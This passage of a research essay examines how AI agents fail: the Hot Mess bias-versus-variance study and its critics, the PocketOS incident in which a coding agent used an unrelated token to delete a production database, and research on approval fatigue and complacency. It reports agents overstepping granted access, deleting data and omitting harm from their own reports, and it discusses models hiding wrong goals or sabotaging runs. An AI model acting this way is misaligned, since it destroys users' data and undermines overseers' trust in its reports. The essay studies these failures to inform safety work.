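Larger models made fewer errors, but the effect of size on the consistency of those errors is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. In the synthetic test, bias fell much faster than variance as networks grew.

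The critic on LessWrong argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three settings show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. Those two are the survey and the synthetic test, so the critic's reading is fairer for real language models. The researchers now call the relationship inconsistent in their own summary.

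Combining several answers to the same question, which researchers call ensembling, made errors more coherent. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If Model B averaged eight answers, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.03 and its error-incoherence from 60% to about 16%. Averaging would do nothing for Model A. Voting helped in the million-step puzzle for the same reason. Ensembling is much less useful for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file, because an agent can't repeat them and average the results.

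Telling models to reason for longer improved their accuracy and made errors slightly more coherent, except in Sonnet 4. The gain in coherence was much smaller than the rise in incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

### From variable errors to industrial accidents

In their summary for general readers, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect failures like this to be more common than an AI steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. They recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way its developers did not intend, because a model could consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal.

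The Hot Mess paper gives two reasons why the pattern might continue. First, a language model produces one word or action after another, and training has to turn this process into the steady pursuit of a goal. That takes considerable effort, and according to the paper there is no reason to expect it to be easier than giving the model the right goal. Second, small random deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them.

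In the model of expected harm, this would mean a low rate of deliberate attempts by misaligned agents (m) and a higher accident rate (a). Reliability would then mostly reduce harm. People could still use the agents for attacks, and the study does not measure how often they would.

The LessWrong post objects to the first reason. Hägele and colleagues write that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of this kind pursue a fixed goal. The post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which companies have built anyway. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and says that every useful property takes work, but he and the critic disagree about which property companies are working on. Companies are clearly trying to build agents that can pursue long tasks, so the critic expects coherent agents. Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies reduce total error without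 caring how it splits into bias and variance.

### A small share can still be dangerous

If we simplify by treating each failure as either random or systematic, error-incoherence is the share of failures that are random, however many failures there are. Suppose an older agent fails 400 of every 1,000 tasks, and 100 of those failures are systematic. Its error-incoherence is 75%. A newer agent fails only 50 of every 1,000 tasks, and 5 of those failures are systematic, so its error-incoherence is 90%. If people then give the newer agent 100 times as much work, it produces 500 systematic failures where the older one produced 100, even though a larger share of its failures are random.

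The LessWrong post uses a more extreme case, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, to question why its high incoherence should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model would be in a much better position than one with a high bias. If it pursued a goal it was not trained to have, that goal would differ between copies and change over time.

He is probably right about harms that need many copies to work towards the same end for weeks, such as slowly undermining safety research. Variation between copies would also support the argument for early warnings, because one of them would be more likely to act far too soon. But variation offers little protection against harm that a single run can cause. If an agent deliberately sabotaged one run in 100 and did the other 99 perfectly, the formula would attribute 99% of its error to variance.

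### Wrong answers and wrong goals

A model can fail a physics question consistently because it doesn't know the physics. The LessWrong post objects that such an error reflects a lack of ability, whereas misalignment concerns what a model tends to do with its ability. In the synthetic test, the smaller networks had high bias because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal. The finding that larger networks reduce bias first is therefore weak evidence that powerful AI systems will learn the right goals before they become good at pursuing them.

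David Johnston gives the best defence of the study in the discussion below the post. He argues that if AI systems become very competent before they acquire the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with a wrong goal would know how to reach it and have little reason to act at random. Variable failures are therefore evidence against this scenario. Johnston still calls the results "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable systems will be confused or will scheme.

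An AI that hides a wrong goal would be the hardest case for the measure. Sohl-Dickstein says that its errors would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the test includes the situation in which the AI acts on its goal, but the critic expects the AI to look friendly for as long as people are measuring it. If it answers science questions correctly while waiting for a better opportunity, it makes no errors on GPQA for the formula to divide into bias and variance.

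Variance isn't always a fault, either. Another commenter notes that the best strategy in some games is partly random, so a perfect player would choose different moves on different occasions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) adds that answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent between the answers. It cites an experiment in which models gave varying answers when forced to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Sonnet 4's changing answers about disconnection might have a similar explanation.

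Some of the researchers conceded part of the criticism. One said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for alignment. They now write "error-incoherence" and have revised their blog post. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the post's sloppiness but stands by the paper.

### Systematic errors also cause accidents

Hägele and colleagues link variance to accidents and bias to misalignment, but a coding agent can make the same mistake every time without having a wrong goal. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models five attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench bugs. Models often submitted a wrong fix on all five attempts, and the five fixes resembled one another far more than fixes for unrelated bugs did. The models had apparently misread the bug in the same way each time.

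| Model | Average steps per attempt | Attempts that fixed the bug | Share of failed attempts on bugs where all five submitted fixes were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 65% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 50% | 16% |

By the formula for pass-or-fail tasks, these figures imply that variance made up at most about a quarter of GPT-5's error. Five attempts cannot prove that a model always fails, since a model with a 20% chance of fixing a bug would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Gemini's low share also partly reflects attempts in which it submitted nothing. Still, the two models with the longest attempts repeated their mistakes least, and Mehta found that shorter attempts went with more repeated failures, which fits the Hot Mess finding about length.

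Other evidence from coding points to variance. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that, across three runs each by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, successful fixes often appeared in only some of the runs. Coding agents evidently make both random and systematic errors.

Repeated mistakes may be more dangerous for supervisors than random ones, because a person who reruns a task and gets the same wrong result will probably trust it more. Mehta also gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. In 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the model, the agent changed the correct code anyway. This systematic tendency causes accidental harm and can be explained without a hidden goal.

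Random-looking errors may also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an agent can lose track of information it saw earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. Its author expects the first cause to dominate on long tasks, which agrees with HORIZON's evidence that agents forget earlier constraints. If so, repeating the crucial information just before a risky step should prevent many failures. The author proposed testing this but has not done so.

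### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. The newest models still give different results on repeated attempts. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins, compares two attempts at each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on 28% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33%, and each model's two scores on a task differed by 15 to 16 points on average. Guidance about what the circuit does narrowed the gap to 11 points for Astra and 7 for Opus. Two attempts per task are too few to estimate how much of the error comes from variance.

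Graham and colleagues found much less inconsistency on short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obvious right answer. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This suggests that these models hold fairly stable positions on clear questions. It doesn't contradict the finding about length, because the questions involved no tools or long tasks.

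Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the raw data from the Hot Mess study. Both claims could be true, because a measure that counts repeated success as consistency will usually rise as models become more accurate, even if the remaining errors become more random.

Contradictions were far more common in models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned by training them on narrow data, such as insecure code. One such model, asked 20 times who it was, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Researchers use models like this as stand-ins for dangerous AI systems, but the instability may come from the narrow training. It is therefore weak evidence that a model that became misaligned in ordinary training would be just as unstable.

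Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets, where they believed the training goal matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of that reward could cause most of a capable model's remaining errors as other errors disappear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face look more like this case than like an operator distracted by poetry, because they persistently pursued their task beyond its limits.

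## An accident by a coding agent: the PocketOS database

Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look like industrial accidents. A small accident of this kind happened in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent's mistake was simple, but it did so much damage because the agent had found a password-like token that gave it access to everything the company stored with its cloud provider.

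### What happened

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote before he got the data back. His company was using Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, and had set it to run Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. The deletion happened on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

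1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found that some login details did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. The volume was at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
3. It searched for a token that would let it give Railway commands, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
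4. It sent a single command. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS's live data and backups disappeared together. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

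It did so on 27 April. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full" and reproduces Crane's message confirming the recovery.

### What Crane and Railway dispute

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts give the same order of events and differ mainly on how Railway's system worked.

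| Question | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete a database? | Railway's tokens all had full powers, and nothing warned him of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process made the broadest one the easiest choice |
| Why did nothing stop the deletion? | The system asked for no confirmation | The system obeyed a valid token, as automated scripts expect, but lacked the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard had |
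| Were there backups? | They were on the same volume as the data | Railway also kept emergency copies at another site |

Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, so Crane was wrong that it could not restrict tokens at all. But the restrictions Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live site's data.

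Railway had reason to know about the missing delay. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee said that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Railway's emergency copies do not cover every kind of loss either. A later customer deleted data with a command inside the database and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume.

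Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### The agent's mistakes and the system's

The agent assumed that its command would affect only the staging environment, and it didn't check this or ask Crane. It also used a token that nobody had given it for the task. The harm was accidental, but a misaligned agent might also take a credential to get past an obstacle.

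When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he calls a confession, saying it had broken every principle it was given. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. The agent plainly broke one rule it quoted, which was never to guess. But the other rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and does not mention cloud storage. Also, an explanation that a model writes afterwards is not a record of what led it to act.

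The remaining faults were in the system around the agent. Railway accepted a token with excessive powers, deleted the volume immediately and kept the ordinary backups on that same volume. PocketOS left the token in a file that the agent could read and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere.

These faults determined how much harm the mistake did. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the command would have failed or deleted test data. With the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added, PocketOS could have undone the deletion as soon as Crane noticed it. Without Railway's emergency copies, PocketOS would have lost three months of records, apart from what Crane could rebuild by hand. In the model of expected harm, the accident rate (a) is the same in all these cases, but the harm per accident (s) ranges from almost nothing to a loss that could ruin a small company. The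 agent's skill had little effect on the harm, since anyone with the token could have sent the same command.

The damage took one step, so the buffer argument offers no protection against an accident like this.

### Similar deletions

The Replit assistant deleted a live database at the company SaaStr in July 2025. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident as a simulation to test what had caused it. They gave agents a bug to fix in a project whose software tests used the same database as the live site, so running the tests wiped 1,206 records. They also built a control version, identical except that the tests used a temporary database.

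Current models wiped the live records in about half of their attempts at the first version and in none of their 15 attempts at the control version. The models and the task were the same, so the difference in harm came from what the tests could reach. This is better evidence than the PocketOS incident, which nobody can rerun with a different token.

Wang and colleagues also describe how Claude Code removed the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club with a command that tears down cloud infrastructure. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

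It is less clear whether an AI agent caused a loss in Sweden in October. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The channel, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* (in Russian) reports three statements TV4 made in a single day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI cause, its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and finally TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at the production company, "not AI".

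Wang and colleagues list this as a case in which the original source contradicts the headline. TV4 has an interest in how the loss is explained, though, and giving an agent too much access would also be a human error. According to the programme director, the main problem was the production company's failed backups. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* puts the loss at several hundred days of work.

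### Would a more capable agent have avoided it?

Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, and he pointed out that he was already using the best one Anthropic sold. Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters by running five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 108 simulations of reported incidents. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of their attempts, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%.

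That result understates what better models could do, because all five were recent. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents that none of the five had repeated, so progress had already removed some mistakes. On 63 of the simulations, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its attempts, compared with 15% to 35% for the five. The software around the model matters too. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on ten simulations of destructive actions, and each caused harm in only one. In the Replit simulation, both asked for permission first.

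The one accident that both products repeated involved files stored in iCloud. The agent copied empty placeholders instead of the files, then deleted the originals. The copies passed the check the user had asked for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer made this mistake.

The agents rarely recognised the danger even when they had the information. In 64 of 164 harmful attempts, the agent had already read something that showed the hazard but never mentioned it before acting. In the simulations where each model most often caused harm, the researchers then added a warning to the results that the agent's tools returned, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only one of 40 attempts, but the other models still did so in up to 62%. Repeating the rule in the user's message worked much less well, and harm remained at 67% to 80%.

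PocketOS's agent already had written rules. A warning from Railway's system that the volume held live customer data, shown when the agent sent its command, would probably have helped more than another rule.

A better agent would probably have checked Railway's documentation or asked Crane before deleting anything. But it takes some skill to find a token in an unrelated file and write a working command to a cloud provider, and a much weaker agent might have given up when the login details did not match. So greater capability helps prevent this kind of accident only if the agent becomes more careful as well as better at getting round obstacles.

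### How often agents cause accidents

Nobody knows how often agents cause accidents, because nobody counts all the tasks that people give them. Two studies have counted incidents systematically. In one, Wang and colleagues searched the web for reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and checked each one against the most detailed source they could find. They collected 253 incidents and corrected the details of 76. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Some of the 199 were attacks that researchers staged to demonstrate a weakness. Of the 199, 72 caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, and the most common cause was that the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy.

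Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. More use of agents and more press attention could each explain much of that increase.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied complaints about coding tools and AI models that users had posted on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. Three AI models narrowed 16,586 posts to 789 candidates, and three people read those and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Many of these failures would never make the news. In one, Claude Code set up a far more expensive database than a developer needed, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

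Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so the report is useful for finding individual cases but not for measuring how common they are.

Public databases of AI incidents have a stronger bias, because they depend mostly on the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflects how people report incidents more than how often they occur. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the databases also give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

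*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it relevant. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose a dramatic accident has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a dull one has a 50% chance. Their chances of appearing in the database are then 53% and 1.6%. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 dramatic accidents for every dull one.

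The PocketOS accident made a good news story because it took nine seconds and produced a written confession. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, lists "significant data loss". It is dated 27 April, the day Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data.

The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while accidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper says under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, accidents are more common than the counts show, and the typical one is less severe than the reports suggest.

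### Accidental and deliberate harm compared

| | Accident by an incompetent agent | Deliberate harm by a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Most of the known real-world harm from agents | Uncertain, because attackers hide |
| Visibility | Often obvious at once, but sometimes hidden for months | Low until the attacker makes a mistake or finishes |
| Upper limit of damage | Mostly what the agent can already reach | Also whatever further access it can gain |
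| Remedy | Narrower access, delays, separate backups and more careful agents | Narrower access, monitoring and fewer attempts |

Wang and colleagues left out incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so their figure of 62 out of 72 excludes attacks like the espionage campaign of 2025. It shows that agents harm their own users mostly by accident, but not how often criminals use agents to attack other people.

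Accidents can be hard to notice, partly because agents describe their own work inaccurately. In 77 of 136 harmful attempts in the simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm. The $2,400 bill shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Still, a person who loses a database by accident usually wants to find the cause, whereas an attacker wants to stay hidden.

The greatest difference between an accident and an attack is how far the damage can go. PocketOS recovered partly because nothing was trying to destroy Railway's emergency copies. An attacker would have looked for those copies, and perhaps for other companies' data. An accident could also be catastrophic if the agent controlled something critical, and copies of one model could make the same mistake at many companies. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of such repetition when they went back to the harmful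 step in 208 harmful attempts and let the same model choose again. They classed only 14 of the attempts as rare slips. Unlike an accident, though, a capable attacker adapts when people respond.

Some protections work much better against mistakes than against an opponent. Wang and colleagues tested checks outside the model, such as spending limits and lists of permitted actions. With these checks, the five models together caused harm in 4% of attempts. The figure rose to 28% when the researchers rewrote some of the simulations to get round the checks. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of simulations.

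Requiring a simulated user to confirm risky actions prevented all harm, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only 26% of its tasks, compared with 40% with no protections. The simulated user approved only what the task required, and real people may approve much more.

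## How people supervise agents that usually work: Claude Code and driver assistance

Real people supervise agents less strictly than the simulated user in Wang and colleagues' tests, and an agent's imperfect reliability can weaken their supervision in two ways. If the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, people start to approve everything or give it wider access. If it rarely fails, they stop watching it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are good evidence that people approve almost every request, but weaker evidence that they have stopped checking its work. Research on older forms of automation suggests that attention fades when a system works well for a long time, and investigators found this kind of inattention behind a fatal car crash in 2024.

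### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic wrote in a March post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users then accepted 93% of the requests. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

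If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also look harder at some decisions than at others, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Giving plans more attention is reasonable, because a plan concerns what the user wants, whereas a permission request often concerns one routine command in the middle of other work.

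Many users have stopped the permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, through which an agent can run nearly any command. The PocketOS accident showed how much damage an agent with such broad access can do.

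Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Combining the two would have blocked only six more commands than the classifier alone.

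Real developers would probably do better, since the testers were not protecting their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the artificial setting does not easily explain why the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

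### Carelessness or a change of method?

People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

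Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Its own employees did something similar between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, while they went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3. It is sensible to step in less often because the agent needs less help.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it looks, because people interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures for automatic approval and interruptions are separate averages,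 so they do not show whether people watch the sessions where they approved everything in advance.

The absolute increase is also small. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones. The most experienced users are also unusual and may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day.

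*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, about 69% of it from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back in their next message, often to correct the agent or report that something did not work. People therefore notice many of the agent's mistakes, mostly after it has stopped.

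However, users may look less closely when the agent writes all the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that ended up in the project, and that share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent's code was better or the users were less strict. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in code from these sessions as in code that people wrote, which makes it more likely that users were less strict. Differences between users and projects could explain part of that gap.

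On this evidence, users mostly check whether the agent did what they asked, and pay less attention to whether it did so safely. Such checks would catch a program that doesn't run but could miss a deleted backup or a leaked password.

Anthropic has responded by taking most approval decisions away from users. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. Users make the decision only when Claude asks them to, or when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

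This probably makes the agent safer for people who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a March test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier allowed 17% of the harmful actions. Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review of important systems.

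Auto mode reduces approval fatigue by removing most approval requests, but it leaves users supervising a system that rarely prompts them.

### Complacency

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people who supervise automation in industrial plants. Engineers had automated the normal running of a process and left an operator to watch for faults. They did this partly because they considered people unreliable, but they still relied on a person to notice when the automation went wrong.

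Experiments on attention had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the basic monitoring for rare faults, so an automatic alarm must do it. But someone must then notice when the alarm breaks, and an operator will not monitor it effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

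She also pointed out that a person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer is faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is roughly how the users in SWE-chat supervise their agents. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skill to take over, which they have to do when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge therefore expected that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training. Nearly 30 years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persisted.

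Companies can test for complacency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers fake proposals that contain serious errors, and stopping them before they take effect. It also recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approvals are only a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than the company's policy allows. Bainbridge warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Occasional tests should do less damage to trust, especially if the company tells reviewers afterwards which proposals were fake.

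### A fatal crash in San Antonio

Driver assistance is a useful comparison because investigators have recorded in detail what the supervisors were doing. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

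On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise on. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. A driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes and narrowly avoided the Honda, but the Ford hit it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. The Honda's driver, who had drunk heavily, died.

Police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen, repeatedly looking away from the road with only short glances back. The NTSB concluded that he had enough opportunity to notice the Honda but did not respond because the screen distracted him and he relied too much on the automation. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

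Ford had installed a camera to prevent this kind of inattention. It alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five seconds, but a brief look ahead reset the timer. At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in five seconds. The NTSB also found that the car's automatic braking probably could not cope with a stationary vehicle at that speed at night, which left the driver as the only safeguard.

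In the other crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, a Ford hit two stopped cars and killed two people. The driver had been drinking, so the crash is a less clear example of complacency. The camera recorded her facing the road in the last five seconds, but she was apparently holding a phone in her line of sight. Ford's system checked where her eyes were pointing, but a driver can look toward the road without watching the traffic, just as a user can click "approve" without reading the command.

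The crashes do not show how much BlueCruise increased the danger. Drivers without it also look at screens and hit stationary cars, and the NTSB did not compare the rates. Its conclusion about the San Antonio crash rests mainly on the driver's pattern of glances. This is good evidence that he was not supervising the car, but weaker evidence that he would have watched the road if he had been driving himself.

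### How far the comparison holds

A coding agent's user usually has more time to catch mistakes than a driver does. Developers can test the agent's code, compare it with the old version and undo changes before anyone relies on them. Anthropic considers software unusually easy to supervise for this reason, and warns that its findings may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible. Most of an agent's mistakes can therefore be undone, unlike a car crash. But 0.8% of the roughly one million actions in Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 actions that a user could not undo after reviewing the work.

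In other respects, users of software agents may supervise them worse than drivers supervise cars. Drivers risk their lives when they stop watching, while a developer usually risks some wasted work. Any driver can tell that a stationary car is dangerous, but someone who can't program may not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it. The San Antonio driver failed despite having a stronger motive to watch and an easier judgement to make than many users of software agents have.

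Software agents are better suited to the remedy Bainbridge suggested, because an automatic check can read every command. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked about as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But her question about broken alarms still applies, because a user who relies on the classifier will probably not look for the harmful actions it allows.

### Uncaught failures: an invented example

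Complacency reduces the benefit of a more reliable agent, and can cancel it if people also use the agent more. Suppose a company replaces its agent twice, each time with one that fails a tenth as often, and its supervisors pay less attention each time. All the figures are invented.

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share that supervisors catch | Uncaught failures per 1,000 tasks | Tasks given to the agent | Total uncaught failures |
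|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 100,000 | 90 |

Each agent fails 100 times in total, because the tenfold growth in use cancels the tenfold fall in the failure rate. Uncaught failures rise from 5 to 90 only because supervision weakens. If supervisors still caught 95% of failures, uncaught failures would stay at 5.

If use stayed at 1,000 tasks, each new agent would leave fewer uncaught failures than the one before. The best agent fails only once in 1,000 tasks, so it would leave fewer than the worst agent even if nobody supervised it. But the middle agent would leave more than the agent it replaced if supervisors caught fewer than half of its failures. Even if they catch 60%, as in the table, the total rises if use grows by more than a quarter.

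Growth of that size is plausible. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, although this doesn't measure how many tasks each project gives to agents. The table also treats all failures as equally harmful, but people would probably give a more reliable agent more sensitive work.

The example assumes that supervisors are good at catching an unreliable agent's failures. If they caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, at every level of reliability, uncaught failures per 1,000 tasks would fall from about 86 to 8.6 and then to 0.9. Losing that little supervision would hardly matter, so better reliability would reduce harm almost in proportion. That rate is probably too low for ordinary mistakes, given how often users in SWE-chat pushed back. It may be more accurate for rare destructive actions,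 where the agent's reliability would matter more than the user's attention.

### Do failures make people pay for checks?

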